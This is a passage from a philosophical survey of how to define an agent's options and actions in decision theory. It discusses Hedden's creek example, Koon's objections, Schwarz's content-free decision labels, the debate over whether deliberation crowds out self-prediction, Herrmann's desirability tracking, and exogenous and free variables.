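Schwarz's simpler response is to reject Lehrer's description of phobias. In *The Mystery of Agency*, he argues that a phobia is a kind of fear, and that fears work by motivating people to avoid things. Someone terrified of spiders can touch one, but touching it has a very low utility for her. This account suits decision theory, which already uses utilities to represent aversions. It is less convincing for Wolf's victim, who does not compare screaming with silence and find screaming worse.

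### Options as decisions

Hedden started from a different problem, that people are often unsure what they can do. In his main example, Jane is hiking and comes to a creek. She is in fact able to ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back, and fording it would be best. But the water is thigh-deep and fast, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. If her options are whatever she is able to do, then under decision theory she should ford the creek, which Hedden thinks is the wrong advice.

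The expected utility formula ranks fording the creek above turning back because "Jane fords the creek" entails that she gets across. Her credence that the water sweeps her away, given that she fords the creek, is therefore zero, so the danger doesn't affect the score. Suppose getting across is worth 10, turning back 0 and being swept away −100, and her credence that she would get across if she decided to is 0.3. "Ford the creek" scores 10. If the option is instead "decide to ford the creek", it scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−100) = −67, which is much worse than turning back.

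Hedden is interested in what a person ought to do in light of her own beliefs. This "ought" is supposed to guide her, to give others a basis for criticising her, and to predict what she will do if she is rational. He derives three constraints from these roles:

- Ability: if something is an option for an agent, she is able to do it.
- Belief: if something is an option for an agent, she believes that she is able to do it.
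- Supervenience: any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

To argue for supervenience, he supposes that Jane has a twin who is in exactly the same mental state but cannot ford the creek in front of her. If their options differed, neither could tell from what she knew whether she ought to ford the creek or go home. We would also have to predict that one would wade in and the other would turn round, although they were thinking exactly the same thing.

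These constraints rule out the obvious lists of options. A list of everything Jane can do includes fording the creek, which she does not believe she can do. A list of everything she believes she can do may include impossible things. A list of everything she knows she can do violates supervenience, because she and her twin might both be confident of getting across when only one of them is right. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make at the time, such as deciding to ford the creek or to turn back.

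This definition still contains the word "able". Hedden does not commit to an account of what makes an agent able to make a decision, but he argues that on any attractive account this ability depends only on the agent's beliefs and desires. On Michael Bratman's view, for instance, a person can decide to do something if and only if she does not believe the decision would be ineffective. Suppose someone will pay you to decide now to drink a mild toxin later, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. You apparently cannot make this decision, because you know you would change your mind before drinking.

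Bratman's condition avoids free-will vocabulary, as the definition requires, once we understand what a decision is, but it may give the wrong result for Lehrer's man. He may well believe, correctly, that he would take a red sweet if he decided to, and the condition then implies that he can decide to take one. Hedden allows that desires might also affect what someone can decide, and that an incredibly deep aversion to murder could make someone unable to decide to commit one. He does not say how deep an aversion must be to remove an option rather than make it unattractive.

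His proposal does have a practical advantage, which he illustrates with a professor invited to write an article. The best outcome is that the professor accepts and writes it. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it, which he expects to happen if he accepts. If his options are to accept or decline, he should decline. If they are to accept and write, accept and not write, or decline, he should accept and write. If the options are decisions, there is only one list of them, and given what the professor believes about himself, he should decide to decline.

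In *What Are Our Options?*, Douglas Portmore instead defines an agent's options at a given time as the actions, or sets of actions, that are "scrupulously securable" by her at that time. Roughly, an agent can secure a later action if her present intentions would ensure that she performs it. Writing the article could then be one of the professor's options if resolving now to write it would ensure that he does. To apply this test, though, we need to know which intentions he can form.

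### Koon's argument that nobody would have any options

In Frankfurt's 1969 example, an intervener watches for what the agent is about to decide, and someone in his position could prevent the decision itself. If a demon is watching Jane's brain and will strike her down before she can decide to ford the creek, she is unable to decide to ford it, though a twin with no demon is able to. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to an agent whom a demon is disrupting in this way.

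Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, finds this reply too generous. He imagines that he has some savings and could decide to invest them, to buy lottery tickets, or to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would step in only if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He buys the tickets. Surely we can still criticise him for not investing, despite the angel. Hedden later narrowed his reply to cover only demons who block the option that looks best to the agent. Koon therefore replaces the angel with an imp who would block only the investment. It would still be irrational for Koon to choose the woodchipper over the tickets.

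Koon then gives a more general argument, which needs no demons:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate in the same mental state who is about to die, perhaps because of a bus she has not seen.
2. Even making a decision takes some time, and the duplicate has none left, so she cannot do anything.
3. By the ability constraint, the duplicate has no options.
4. By the supervenience constraint, the original agent has the same options as her duplicate, which is to say none.

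The argument applies to every agent at every moment, whether options are decisions or bodily movements. People need time to decide, and we want to say that they have options, even if an ideally rational agent would need no time, as Hedden has said elsewhere.

Koon keeps the ability constraint, because without it we could blame people for not having cured cancer. He therefore gives up supervenience and accepts that agents can be wrong about what their options are. This is a problem for anyone who wants decision theory to guide people, but it may be a tolerable one. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that decision theory can guide us even though we are never perfectly reliable about which acts are available to us, or even about our own credences and utilities.

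Without supervenience, we have less reason to confine options to the mind. On Koon's account, an option specifies exactly what each muscle or mental faculty under the agent's conscious control will do over the next short interval. This is close to Davidson's claim that we never do more than move our bodies, and it gives a principled answer to how finely we should divide the options. But it takes for granted which parts of the body the agent consciously controls and which combinations of movements she can perform.

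### Schwarz's defence of Lewis

Hedden presented the creek as a counterexample to Jeffrey and Lewis. Schwarz argues in *What are our options? (again)* that it does not refute Lewis, who did not count everything an agent can do as an option. In his example, Bob correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch.

| | Button is a light switch | Button is not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
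| Bob presses it | A₁ | A₂ |
| Bob does not press it | A₃ | A₄ |

Bob can turn on the light by pressing the button, which makes A₁ true. But he can also leave the switch alone, so A₃ should count as an option if A₁ does. The partition would then need at least one more member to cover A₂ and A₄. Bob cannot make any such proposition true, because he cannot make the button something other than a light switch. So on Lewis's definition, turning on the light by pressing the button is not an option. Fording the creek is not an option for Jane either, because it entails that she is strong enough to cross, and she cannot make it true that she is too weak.

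However, Schwarz thinks the same reasoning shows a different flaw in the definition. Suppose Bob can make P true and Q is a fact he cannot affect. In general, he can then make "P and Q" true, which is more detailed than P alone. So the most detailed propositions he can make true all entail Q, and none of them covers the possibilities in which Q is false. They therefore don't form a partition, so in many situations nothing counts as an option.

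Schwarz had earlier suggested that an option must be under the agent's full control, meaning that he can make each thing it entails either true or false, leaving aside trivialities and things he has already ruled out. A₁ fails this condition because it entails that the button is a light switch. "Bob presses the button", which covers A₁ and A₂, meets it. But "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch", which covers A₁ and A₄, seems to meet it too, so Schwarz concluded that the condition was too weak. Both propositions are true if Bob presses the button, but he can knowingly bring about only the first.

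### Options without content

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz defines "can" so that an agent can do whatever some available decision would bring about. He counts a decision as available when the agent would make it under at least one possible variation in what she believes and wants. When a hiker comes to a junction, whether she turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires, and on how she combines them to reach a decision. Someone who falls out of a helicopter, by contrast, will hit the ground whatever she believes and wants.

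The definition includes decisions because people do not control everything that depends on their mental states. The hiker's beliefs could vary to include the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but she cannot make herself believe this by deciding to. Schwarz uses "decision" to mean an internal state, not necessarily conscious, whose role is to control behaviour in accordance with the agent's beliefs and desires.

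He agrees with Hedden that options are something like decisions, but he doubts that propositions such as "I decide to shoot" can represent them. In an example of Jeffrey's, a marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways and adjusts it as the wind changes. "He decides to shoot at the target" is true of all these ways, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A description of the exact forces in his joints would, but the marksman would not know which description fitted his choice.

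Jeffrey's own solution was to represent each choice by the probabilities it gives to various results. A robot that signals its motors to move left might be choosing a 0.8 probability of moving left and a 0.2 probability of staying still. If it then learns that the floor may be slippery, the probabilities might change to 0.5 and 0.5. Schwarz asks how the robot could work out the new probabilities.

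He answers by giving each control state X its own label, X\*, and letting the agent have probabilities about the labels. X\* has no content, so it does not mean "I move left" or "I send a current down the red wire". The robot knows about X\* only from experience of what tends to happen when it chooses X\*. It might learn that the probability of moving left given X\* is 0.8 on a dry floor and lower on a slippery one. When it chooses X\*, it becomes certain of X\*, and the control state X normally follows. This certainty is harmless because X\* entails nothing about the floor or the motors. The marksman can have thousands of labels, and Bob can choose one that he expects will lead him to press the button, whatever the button does.

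This is a good way for an agent to represent its options. Schwarz calls these options fictions, because when the robot chooses X\*, its decision module actually sends a signal and updates a database. An observer cannot use the labels to identify which events in the robot are its choices, because there is one label for each control state and the observer must already know which states those are.

### Whether "decision" or "trying" can be defined

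Schwarz also explains why theorists keep defining options as something more internal to the agent. Suppose a physician ought to give her patient drug A. Somebody may have switched the drugs, so perhaps her option is to give whatever is in the packet marked A. But the packet may be empty, or she may have a seizure before she opens it. It seems safest to say that her option is to try, but a demon might prevent her from trying too.

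Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that a person can try to do something even if she is certain she will fail, as when someone pushes a brick wall as hard as she can to prove it will not fall over. They also argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it. If so, nobody can fail at trying, which makes tryings good candidates for options.

This blocks one regress, but it doesn't help the conditional analysis. On that analysis, Lehrer's man can try to take a red sweet if he would try to take it were he to try to try. Given Holguín and Lederman's thesis, that conditional is true of every person and every action, so it can't distinguish what people can try to do from what they can't. Holguín and Lederman also don't define trying. They suspect that action and trying are both primitive concepts, and that neither can be analysed in terms of the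 other. Explaining action in terms of trying would therefore leave trying unexplained.

Schwarz's definition of a decision is more promising because it relies on belief, desire and causation, without mentioning choice or freedom. It also seems to classify blushing correctly. A person may blush because she believes that people saw her mistake and wishes they hadn't. Her blushing then depends on her beliefs and desires, but the state that causes it does not control her behaviour in accordance with them, since she would much rather not blush.

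The definition still depends on what counts as a "possible variation" of someone's beliefs and desires. Schwarz asks whether wanting to touch the spider is a possible variation for someone with severe arachnophobia, and leaves the question open. If the possible variations include only desires she is able to have, the definition is circular. If they include any conceivable desire, the definition avoids that circularity, but then a phobia never removes an option. Schwarz is inclined to accept this conclusion anyway.

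It also matters how we define belief and desire. Many economists define a person's utilities by her dispositions to choose. If we define desires this way, defining decisions in terms of desires is circular. The definition is not circular if desires are brain states that we could identify without first knowing what the person chooses.

Demons that interfere with decisions remain a problem even for this definition. Schwarz imagines a demon who, whenever he notices someone forming a decision to turn right, causes them to decide to turn left, and vice versa. A rational person with good reason to turn left would end up deciding to turn right, which has the lower expected utility. Schwarz prefers to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only where the agent has full control over her decisions. If he explained "full control" as nothing interfering between her deliberation and her decision,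 he would have to say which of the decision's many causes in the brain count as interference. For that he would need the account of causation "in the right way" that Davidson despaired of finding.

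## Actions as what a deliberating agent does not predict

The proposals so far were attempts to specify what an agent can do, but another approach is to consider what she believes she will do. In the earlier model of a bet on a coin toss, the graph doesn't show which variable the agent chooses, ACTION or WORLD, though her credences might. While she deliberates, she gives heads a probability of one half. Several philosophers hold that she should give no probability to placing the bet. If they are right, we could define an action variable as one to which a deliberating agent assigns no probability.

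This definition doesn't use words such as "can" or "free", and an agent could apply it before she acts by consulting her own credences. But the philosophers whose arguments support it mostly start with something they already regard as an action and conclude that the agent should not assign it a probability. A definition also needs the converse, that whatever lacks a probability is an action.

### Spohn's two principles

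The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has argued since the 1970s that a model of someone's decision must not contain her probabilities for the actions she is deciding among. His reason, restated in *The Core of Free Will* (2007), is that these probabilities play no part in the choice. To choose between A and B, she needs to know how much she wants the possible results and how likely each result is if she does A and if she does B. Even the evidential formula for expected utility uses only probabilities conditional on an option, so A gets the same score whether she thinks she is 1% or 99% likely to do it. Spohn says in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* that he has never seen a decision rule that ranks actions by how probable they are.

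The principle applies only to the actions the agent is now deliberating about. People do predict their later actions, as when someone says that she is unlikely to wear shorts next winter. Spohn takes her to mean that she is unlikely to face a decision in which wearing shorts would be best. Ledwig replies in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory* that people can't always mean this. Someone who says that she is unlikely to run 100 metres in nine seconds may well expect to be in a race where doing so would be best. Spohn could answer that her time is an outcome, like the golfer's ball going into the hole, and that her action is to run as fast as she can.

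From the first principle Spohn derives a second, that action variables are exogenous in the agent's own model. The derivation relies on the standard theory of causal models with probabilities. Suppose that a woman is deciding whether to have lunch, and that her model includes hunger as a cause of having it. If the model gives a probability for hunger, and a probability for lunch with and without hunger, these together fix a probability for lunch. To leave lunch without one, she has to leave out the arrow from hunger. An observer's model can keep the arrow. Spohn obtains the agent's model from the observer's by deleting the arrows that point into her actions, and he concludes that her actions are uncaused from her perspective even if they are fully determined from the observer's. (One can also treat exogeneity itself as the mark of an action, without mentioning belief.)

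### The betting argument

Spohn also argues that a person's credence in her own action would not show up in the bets she accepts, as credences normally do. If she will buy a bet that costs 2 and pays 5 if it rains, her credence in rain is at least 2/5. This inference fails when she can make the bet pay. Suppose doing A is worth 10 to her and doing B is worth 9, and someone offers her a bet that costs 2 and pays 5 if she does B.

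| | She does A | She does B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bet | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 − 2 + 5 = 12 |
| Declines the bet | 10 | 9 |

She should take the bet and do B, for a total of 12, even if she was almost sure before the offer that she would do A. So her taking the bet does not reveal her credence that she would do B.

Whether she takes the bet depends only on whether her net gain would be more than 1, the difference in value between A and B, so the odds don't matter either. If the bet costs 0.2 and pays 0.5, the ratio of cost to prize is still 40%, but taking it and doing B is worth only 9.3, so she declines and does A. If it costs 100 and pays 102, the ratio is about 98%, but she takes it because doing B is then worth 11.

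Ledwig objects that the possible loss matters too. Someone who could win 30 marks by watching a film would refuse the bet if she stood to lose 10,000 marks by missing it, because something might keep her from the cinema. Spohn assumes that the agent has full control over the actions in her model, which removes that risk. The assumption is reasonable in an argument about what actions are like, but a definition of action could not rely on it without first defining control.

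### Levi's version

The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) considers a bet on the better option. Suppose an agent's better option, A, is worth 10 to her, and the bet pays 5 if she does A. At any price up to 5, she can buy the bet, do A, and end up with at least the 10 she would have had without it, so she should be willing to pay the full 5. If her credence that she will do A is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, she is certain that she will do A.

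Levi holds that nobody can treat something as an option while certain that she will not do it. B is therefore not one of her options. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the only options anyone ever has are the best ones, and a theory of rational choice never rules out any option. To avoid this result, Levi denies that a deliberating agent should have credences about her options. He thinks she could have them without contradiction as long as they did not guide her bets or choices, but then they would be useless.

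*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023), a doctoral dissertation, quotes a version of the argument by Frederic Schick that does not depend on bets. In it, the agent knows what she wants, what she expects from each option, and that she will choose the best one. She can work out from this which option she will choose, so she has nothing left to decide.

### Why a missing bet need not mean a missing credence

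Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, accepts that bets cannot measure an agent's credence in what she is about to do, but he denies that this shows she has none. Offering her a bet that she will perform an action gives her a new reason to perform it, which changes how likely she is to do so. Similarly, a cold thermometer cools a drop of warm water, but the drop had a temperature before anyone measured it. Alan Hájek makes essentially the same reply, according to Herrmann.

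Rabinowicz also argues that the betting argument would imply that people have no credences about their future actions, a conclusion most people who accept the argument do not want. A bet offered today on whether someone will do B next month also gives her a new reason to do B. Defenders of the argument could reply that we should imagine her taking the bet and immediately forgetting it, so that it can't influence her next month. Bets could then measure her credences about future actions but not about present ones, since a person who decides on the bet and the action together has no time to forget. Rabinowicz accepts this reply but still thinks it shows only a limit on what bets can measure.

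His objection to Levi is that an agent might buy the bet on A and then not do A, so she shouldn't pay the full 5 unless she trusts herself to do A. Levi replies that "buy the bet and do A" is a single option, which she is certain to carry out if she chooses it. If she doubts that she will do A, he says, she is predicting her behaviour rather than deciding on it.

Levi's view also has the odd consequence that a credence vanishes when deliberation begins. Suppose a man has ordered fish at the same restaurant for years. At noon he is 90% confident that he will order it tonight. In the evening he has the same evidence, but on Levi's view he must give up the credence when he opens the menu and starts to deliberate. Rabinowicz suggests that Levi's supporters could divide the mind into a part that forms credences and a part that makes choices. The man would still have the credence, but the part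 that chooses could not use it.

Rabinowicz doubts that anything needs to be hidden in this way, because credences about one's own actions can be useful. Someone who thinks she is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can save time by not examining it closely. These credences can also explain why some decisions are unstable. If a man believes that Death is probably waiting in whichever city he will choose, then each time he leans towards one city, the other looks safer. Spohn answers that a prediction of one's present choice only follows from the choice and adds nothing to it. That seems right for the man who orders fish, but less so for the man avoiding Death, whose evidence about where Death is waiting includes his own inclination.

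The philosopher James Joyce goes further and argues that a deliberating agent needs credences about her own acts. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) sets out his reasoning. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is a bad argument, but he thinks an agent can avoid it just by keeping the probability of an act out of the calculation of its value. For Joyce, an agent regards A as under her control if she is certain that deciding on A would cause her to do A. She also needs credences about what she will decide, because those credences help cause her to act. Together, these beliefs give her a credence that she will do A.

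Joyce and Hájek both reject Levi's claim that an act stops being an option once the agent is certain she won't do it. In Hájek's example, a person who is certain that she will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. Joyce says that an act remains possible in the relevant sense if only the agent's own decision prevents it, since she could change her mind. Herrmann objects that if she is certain she won't change her mind, this ability doesn't change what she expects to happen. Whether or not his objection succeeds, Hájek and Joyce rely on the words "able" and "could", which a reductive definition can't use.

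### Deciding and finding out

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. They start with Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s treated credences as dispositions to choose some gambles over others. Ramsey noted that when a person considers what will happen if she does p, she isn't trying to discover whether p is true, because she can make it true or false. He treated beliefs as responses to evidence. An intention isn't a response to evidence about what the person will do, so it isn't a belief, but she can then use it as evidence for a belief about what she will do.

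Joyce, in contrast, counts the belief that one will do A as part of the intention to do it, so a person has beliefs about her act the whole time she is deciding. But he also says that a deliberating agent may ignore her earlier evidence about what she is likely to do, which he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. Liu and Price argue that Levi is making the same point when he denies that she can predict her act. On their reading, he means that she can't base a credence in it on ordinary evidence while she is deciding, and Joyce can agree.

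They also point out that whether an agent has a credence about its present choice can depend on what we count as the agent. A man might carry a digital assistant that continually estimates what he will do next from his purchases and restaurant bookings. The man may have no credence about his present choice, but if we treat him and the assistant as a single agent, that agent does have a credence about it.

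Liu and Price seem right that Levi and Joyce are closer than they appear, although Joyce still rejects Levi's inference that an agent who is certain what she will do has lost an option. Their reading also suggests that we could define an action variable as one about which a deliberating agent may set aside her evidence. This is better than defining it as one about which she has no credence, because a person has no credence about many things she knows nothing about. The man in the restaurant knows a lot about what he usually orders, but sets that knowledge aside.

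Liu and Price use the philosopher Richard Moran's idea of transparency to explain why a deliberating agent may decide what to do without predicting it. If someone asks a woman whether she believes that it is raining, she looks at the weather, not into her own mind. If someone asks what she is going to do, she normally considers what would be best to do, not how she has behaved before. In both cases she answers by making up her mind instead of gathering evidence about herself. This is a plausible account of deliberation, but it applies to belief as well as to action. If we defined actions by transparency alone, believing that it is raining would be an action, although she cannot believe it at will.

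### Missing probabilities that do not mark actions

Some outcome variables must also lack probabilities if actions do. Suppose that a student's credence in passing a test is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she goes to a party. If she also had an unconditional credence of 0.6 in passing, she could calculate her credence in studying:

P(study) = (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

So if she has no credence in studying, she can't have one in passing either. Rabinowicz notes that the same is true of every event whose probability depends on what the agent does. The simple definition would therefore count her test result as an action.

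We could try to repair the definition by looking at conditional credences. The student has a credence in passing given that she studies and given that she doesn't. If she also had credences in studying given each test result, she could normally combine all four to work out an unconditional credence in studying, so she must lack at least one. We might then say that the action variable is the one on which her other credences are conditional. But this fails in the earlier model, in which she passes if and only if she studies. Her credence in passing given that she studies is 1, and so is her credence in studying given that she passes. The two variables differ only in that studying causes passing, so the repaired definition would have to mention causes.

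An agent can also lack a credence about a variable she does not influence. Rabinowicz describes a bet in which a person agrees to either buy or sell at a fixed price, and someone else decides which. She may have no idea what he will decide, and Rabinowicz represents her state by every probability from 0 to 1. His decision is not her action. The version about setting evidence aside correctly excludes it, since she has no evidence to set aside, but that version depends more heavily on the word "deliberating".

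Spohn, Levi and Moran don't define deliberation independently of action. For Spohn, deliberating means asking "What shall I do?", which assumes that we know what doing is. Levi says a deliberating agent judges that she has control over A and B. He adds that the same proposition can be an act in one decision and a state of the world in another, so we cannot tell which it is from the proposition alone. Moran distinguishes an inquiry that ends in a true description of one's state of mind from one that ends in forming an attitude. His distinction doesn't mention choice, but to exclude inquiries about the weather, which end in a belief, we would have to specify that the attitude is an intention to act.

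A further problem is that defining choices as events for which the agent has no credence is circular if credences are themselves defined in terms of choices. But the betting argument is most convincing if a credence is a disposition to choose certain gambles, as Ramsey thought. If we separate credences from betting, as Rabinowicz does, we avoid the circle but lose the betting argument for thinking that actions lack credences.

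### Beliefs that make themselves true

David Velleman gives a positive account of control in terms of belief. Suppose a person is sure that believing she will go for a walk would make her go, and that believing she will stay at home would make her stay. She can justifiably believe either, whatever her other evidence, because whichever belief she adopts will turn out to be true. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and Joyce takes decisions to involve self-fulfilling beliefs of this kind.

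Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence on each face saying that the toss has come up that way. The sentence that lands face up is always true, but people can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land, and they aren't entitled to ignore it. So the fact that an agent's belief about what she will do makes itself true doesn't explain why she may disregard what she already knows about herself.

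*A Deliberative Account of Causation* (Fernandes 2016) argues that Velleman's and Joyce's accounts rely on an unexplained ability to believe at will. If the walker chooses a walk by choosing which belief to have, we still don't know what choosing is.

Fernandes also explains freedom in terms of belief, but does not require the agent to choose her beliefs. An agent can deliberate only if her beliefs do not settle how she will decide and her decision settles what she will do. These two conditions explain why she takes several options to be open, even if determinism is true. Fernandes then uses deliberation to explain causation. For example, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it, in order to stay dry, would be good grounds for believing that she will stay dry.

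Fernandes's account would explain why people care about causes, since knowing them leads to good decisions. But anyone who accepts it has to be careful about how they define a decision. Schwarz defines one as a state whose role is to control behaviour, and this control is causal. Combining his definition with Fernandes's account would be circular, because it would explain decisions in terms of causes and causes in terms of decisions.

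Defining actions by self-fulfilling belief also faces a simpler objection. Some people blush whenever they think they are about to, and don't blush when they think they won't. Their beliefs about blushing make themselves true, but they don't choose to blush. Joyce's description of deliberation suggests what this definition is missing. As a person finds out that A is better than the alternatives, she becomes more confident that she will decide on A. But someone who finds out that blushing would be especially embarrassing today does not become more confident that she won't blush.

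### Desirability tracking

Herrmann uses this feature as a definition. An agent takes something to be under her control if her credences about it follow its desirability as she learns more. He uses Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent has credences about her own acts, so he doesn't need to claim that actions lack probabilities.

Let A₁, A₂ and so on be a partition, P the agent's credence, and U Jeffrey's desirability. U(Aᵢ | E) is the desirability of Aᵢ and E being true together, and L(E) is the event that she learns E and nothing more. The agent has complete control over the partition only if, for each Aᵢ, there is something she might learn, Eᵢ, such that

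1. U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ) > U(Aⱼ | Eᵢ) for every other member Aⱼ
2. P(Aᵢ | L(Eᵢ)) = 1

A further requirement is that anything she might learn that meets condition 1 for a member also meets condition 2 for that member. Eᵢ can be an empty piece of information, in which case L(Eᵢ) is the event that she learns nothing.

Herrmann's example is Hyperion, a titan deciding whether to fight the god Apollo. Fighting is worthwhile unless Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. Hyperion can ask the prophet Phoebe whether Artemis will join in, but Phoebe may ignore him. To see how the conditions work, suppose that fighting Apollo alone is worth 10, fighting both is worth −10, and not fighting is worth 0. Hyperion thinks there is a 40% chance that Artemis will join in and a 50% chance that Phoebe will answer, and he knows that her answers are always true.

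If Phoebe says that Artemis is coming, Hyperion would get 0 by not fighting and −10 by fighting, and he is certain that he won't fight. So "Artemis will join in" meets both conditions for not fighting. If Phoebe is silent, he will fight, since the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. He therefore fights if Artemis stays away (probability 0.6) or if she joins in and Phoebe says nothing (probability 0.2). The desirability of fighting is (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10)) / 0.8 = 5, which is more than the 0 he gets by not fighting, so learning nothing meets both conditions for fighting. The partition into fighting and not fighting therefore passes, but the partition into Artemis joining in and staying away fails, because learning that her absence would be useful gives Hyperion no reason to expect that she will stay away.

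Herrmann weakens condition 2 for an agent with only partial control, such as someone trying to hit a target. Learning Eᵢ must make Aᵢ more probable than it would be given that Eᵢ was true, and must not make any of the alternatives more probable.

The definition uses only credence, desirability and learning. It doesn't require that Hyperion could do otherwise, and Herrmann thinks that no agent ever really could. He agrees with Levi that an agent who has taken everything into account is certain what she will do. Until then she is uncertain, because she may still learn something that would change her ranking. Herrmann defines deliberation as this process of learning, whereas Spohn and Levi give no independent definition of it.

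A surprising consequence of this account is that if two tins of soup are equally good and nothing a shopper might learn would make either one better, she does not control which tin she takes. Herrmann accepts this and treats which tin she takes as a fact about the world outside her deliberation. Similarly, jumping into Koon's woodchipper is not an option for someone who is sure that nothing she could learn would make it best. A decision theorist would normally count it as an option, though a terrible one.

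Savage's cook raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose he smells the egg first, and thinks there is an even chance that the smell will tell him whether the egg is good, and otherwise it will tell him nothing. On the earlier values, he will use the bowl if he learns that the egg is good, throw the egg away if he learns that it is rotten, and use the saucer if he learns nothing. These are clearly three options. But Jeffrey's desirability measures how good it would be to learn that one does something, and the cook breaks the egg into the bowl only when he knows that it is good. The bowl therefore has a desirability of 6, the saucer 5.7, and throwing the egg away 5. With no further information, the bowl is the most desirable, but the cook is certain to use the saucer if he learns nothing, so his options fail the test.

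Herrmann also leaves open whether everything that passes the test is under the agent's control. Suppose a woman's butler hears the same weather forecasts as she does and puts her umbrella by the door whenever she would want it there. When she learns rain is coming, an umbrella by the door becomes both more desirable and more probable to her. Her credences track its desirability, but moving the umbrella is the butler's action, not hers.

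Herrmann suggests that one could replace conditional probabilities with causal ones, and perhaps use a causal measure of desirability too. This would help in both cases. When the cook has learned nothing, the causal value of using the bowl is 5.4 rather than 6, so the saucer would rank first. In the other case, the woman's hearing the forecast does not cause the butler to move the umbrella, since he has his own radio. But the definition would then need an account of causation that doesn't mention acts or decisions, which rules out both Lewis's dependency hypotheses as he states them and Fernandes's account.

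### What an observer can find out

All these definitions describe an agent's own point of view, which can be wrong. A man whose arm was paralysed overnight may wake up, consider whether to switch off the alarm, and have credences that track the desirability of doing so. Herrmann's test correctly shows that he takes himself to control the alarm, but he doesn't. The test may be good enough for giving advice, because the man has to decide using what he believes, but an observer who wants to know what he can affect needs more than his beliefs.

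The observer must already know which variables are actions before she can use Spohn's method of deleting the arrows that point into them, so the method cannot help her find them. She could instead look for variables that nobody can predict if the agent hears the prediction. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes such a case, in which researchers have a machine that predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy, but one subject, Bob, does the opposite of whatever it predicts if they show him the prediction. However, a simple circuit that outputs the opposite of any prediction it reads would defeat the machine just as well, and most people would say that the circuit has no options.

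Herrmann's test is more useful to an observer who knows the agent's credences and desires. She might learn them from the agent's brain, if we knew how to identify them there. Otherwise she has to infer them from behaviour, usually by watching what the agent chooses. She could offer the agent bets on several variables and see whether the agent responds to the odds, as with rain, or only to the net gain, as with A and B. This would distinguish the agent's actions from the weather, but only if the observer already counts accepting a bet as an action.

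## Actions as variables set from outside the causal model

Spohn makes an agent's actions exogenous in the agent's own model because he thinks agents should not predict their own actions. A simpler proposal drops this reason and counts any exogenous variable as an action. An observer could then identify the actions in a causal model without knowing what anyone believes.

### Exogenous variables

Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, gives a similar definition of freedom. A variable is free relative to a model if and only if it is exogenous in that model. Miao illustrates this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. A function Q(s, a) gives the value of taking action a in state s. The action is an input to Q, so it is free relative to Q. Another function, π, takes the state and Q and outputs the action with the highest value,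 so the action is not free relative to π. The two descriptions are compatible because a program may have to try every value of a in Q to find the best one. Miao thinks this explains how people can choose freely even if the past determines what they do.

The definition is not circular, because one can understand "function", "input" and "exogenous" without knowing what an action is, and Miao builds causal models out of mathematical functions alone. But under it, far too many variables are free. In one of Miao's examples, rain determines how well wheat grows. Nothing in that model causes the rain, so the rain is free, as is the weather in almost any model that isn't about meteorology. The state s is also an input to Q, so it is as free as the action.

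Miao can accept this, since Miao says that the modeller chooses which variables are exogenous and counts the input to a sorting program as free. But it means we can't use exogeneity to distinguish the rain from taking an umbrella. Miao also defines a stronger notion, on which a variable must be exogenous in every model of interest that contains it. This excludes the rain if we are interested in meteorology, but it also excludes taking the umbrella if we are interested in psychology.

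### Free variables in physics

Physicists use a stricter notion of a free variable in experiments on entangled particles, whose measured properties stay correlated over long distances. In 1964, John Bell proved that quantum mechanics predicts correlations that no theory can reproduce if it limits influences to the speed of light. The proof assumes that the settings of the measuring devices are not correlated with hidden properties of the particles. In a paper from the 1970s, Bell called such settings free variables and said that their values have implications only for events they could influence.

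Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner later stated the condition in terms of probability. Let Γ be all the variables in a model that are outside the causal future of A, meaning that A could not affect them. Then A is free if, for all values a and γ,

P(A = a, Γ = γ) = P(A = a) · P(Γ = γ)

Rain fails this condition because it is correlated with the preceding fall in air pressure. The state of the cook's sixth egg also fails, because it is correlated with how long the egg has been in the cupboard.

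Most of what people do also fails this test. Suppose that rain is forecast on half of all days, and that a woman takes her umbrella on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. She takes it on half of all days, so if her choice were independent of the forecast, rain would be forecast and she would take her umbrella on 25% of days. Both happen on 45% of days. Her choice isn't free in this sense because she sensibly bases it on the forecast. A player's choice in Newcomb's problem fails too, because it is correlated with the prediction. The moment at which a radioactive atom decays may well pass, although nobody would call that an action.

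Bell, who was not trying to define action, pointed out that even a deterministic machine could choose the settings. If the machine chose according to whether the millionth digit of some number was odd or even, the setting would carry information about that digit, but the information would be useless for any other purpose. Physicists need settings that are unrelated to the particles, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine supplies them.

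### Pearl's acts and actions

Pearl accepts that choices have causes, and distinguishes two ways of looking at them. An outside observer sees what a person does as an act, an effect of her state and circumstances and therefore evidence about them. The person deciding sees it as an action, one of the options she is comparing. In *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl also calls these a compelled act and a free act. He says that a person deciding whether to do something should ignore what doing it would reveal about her motives.

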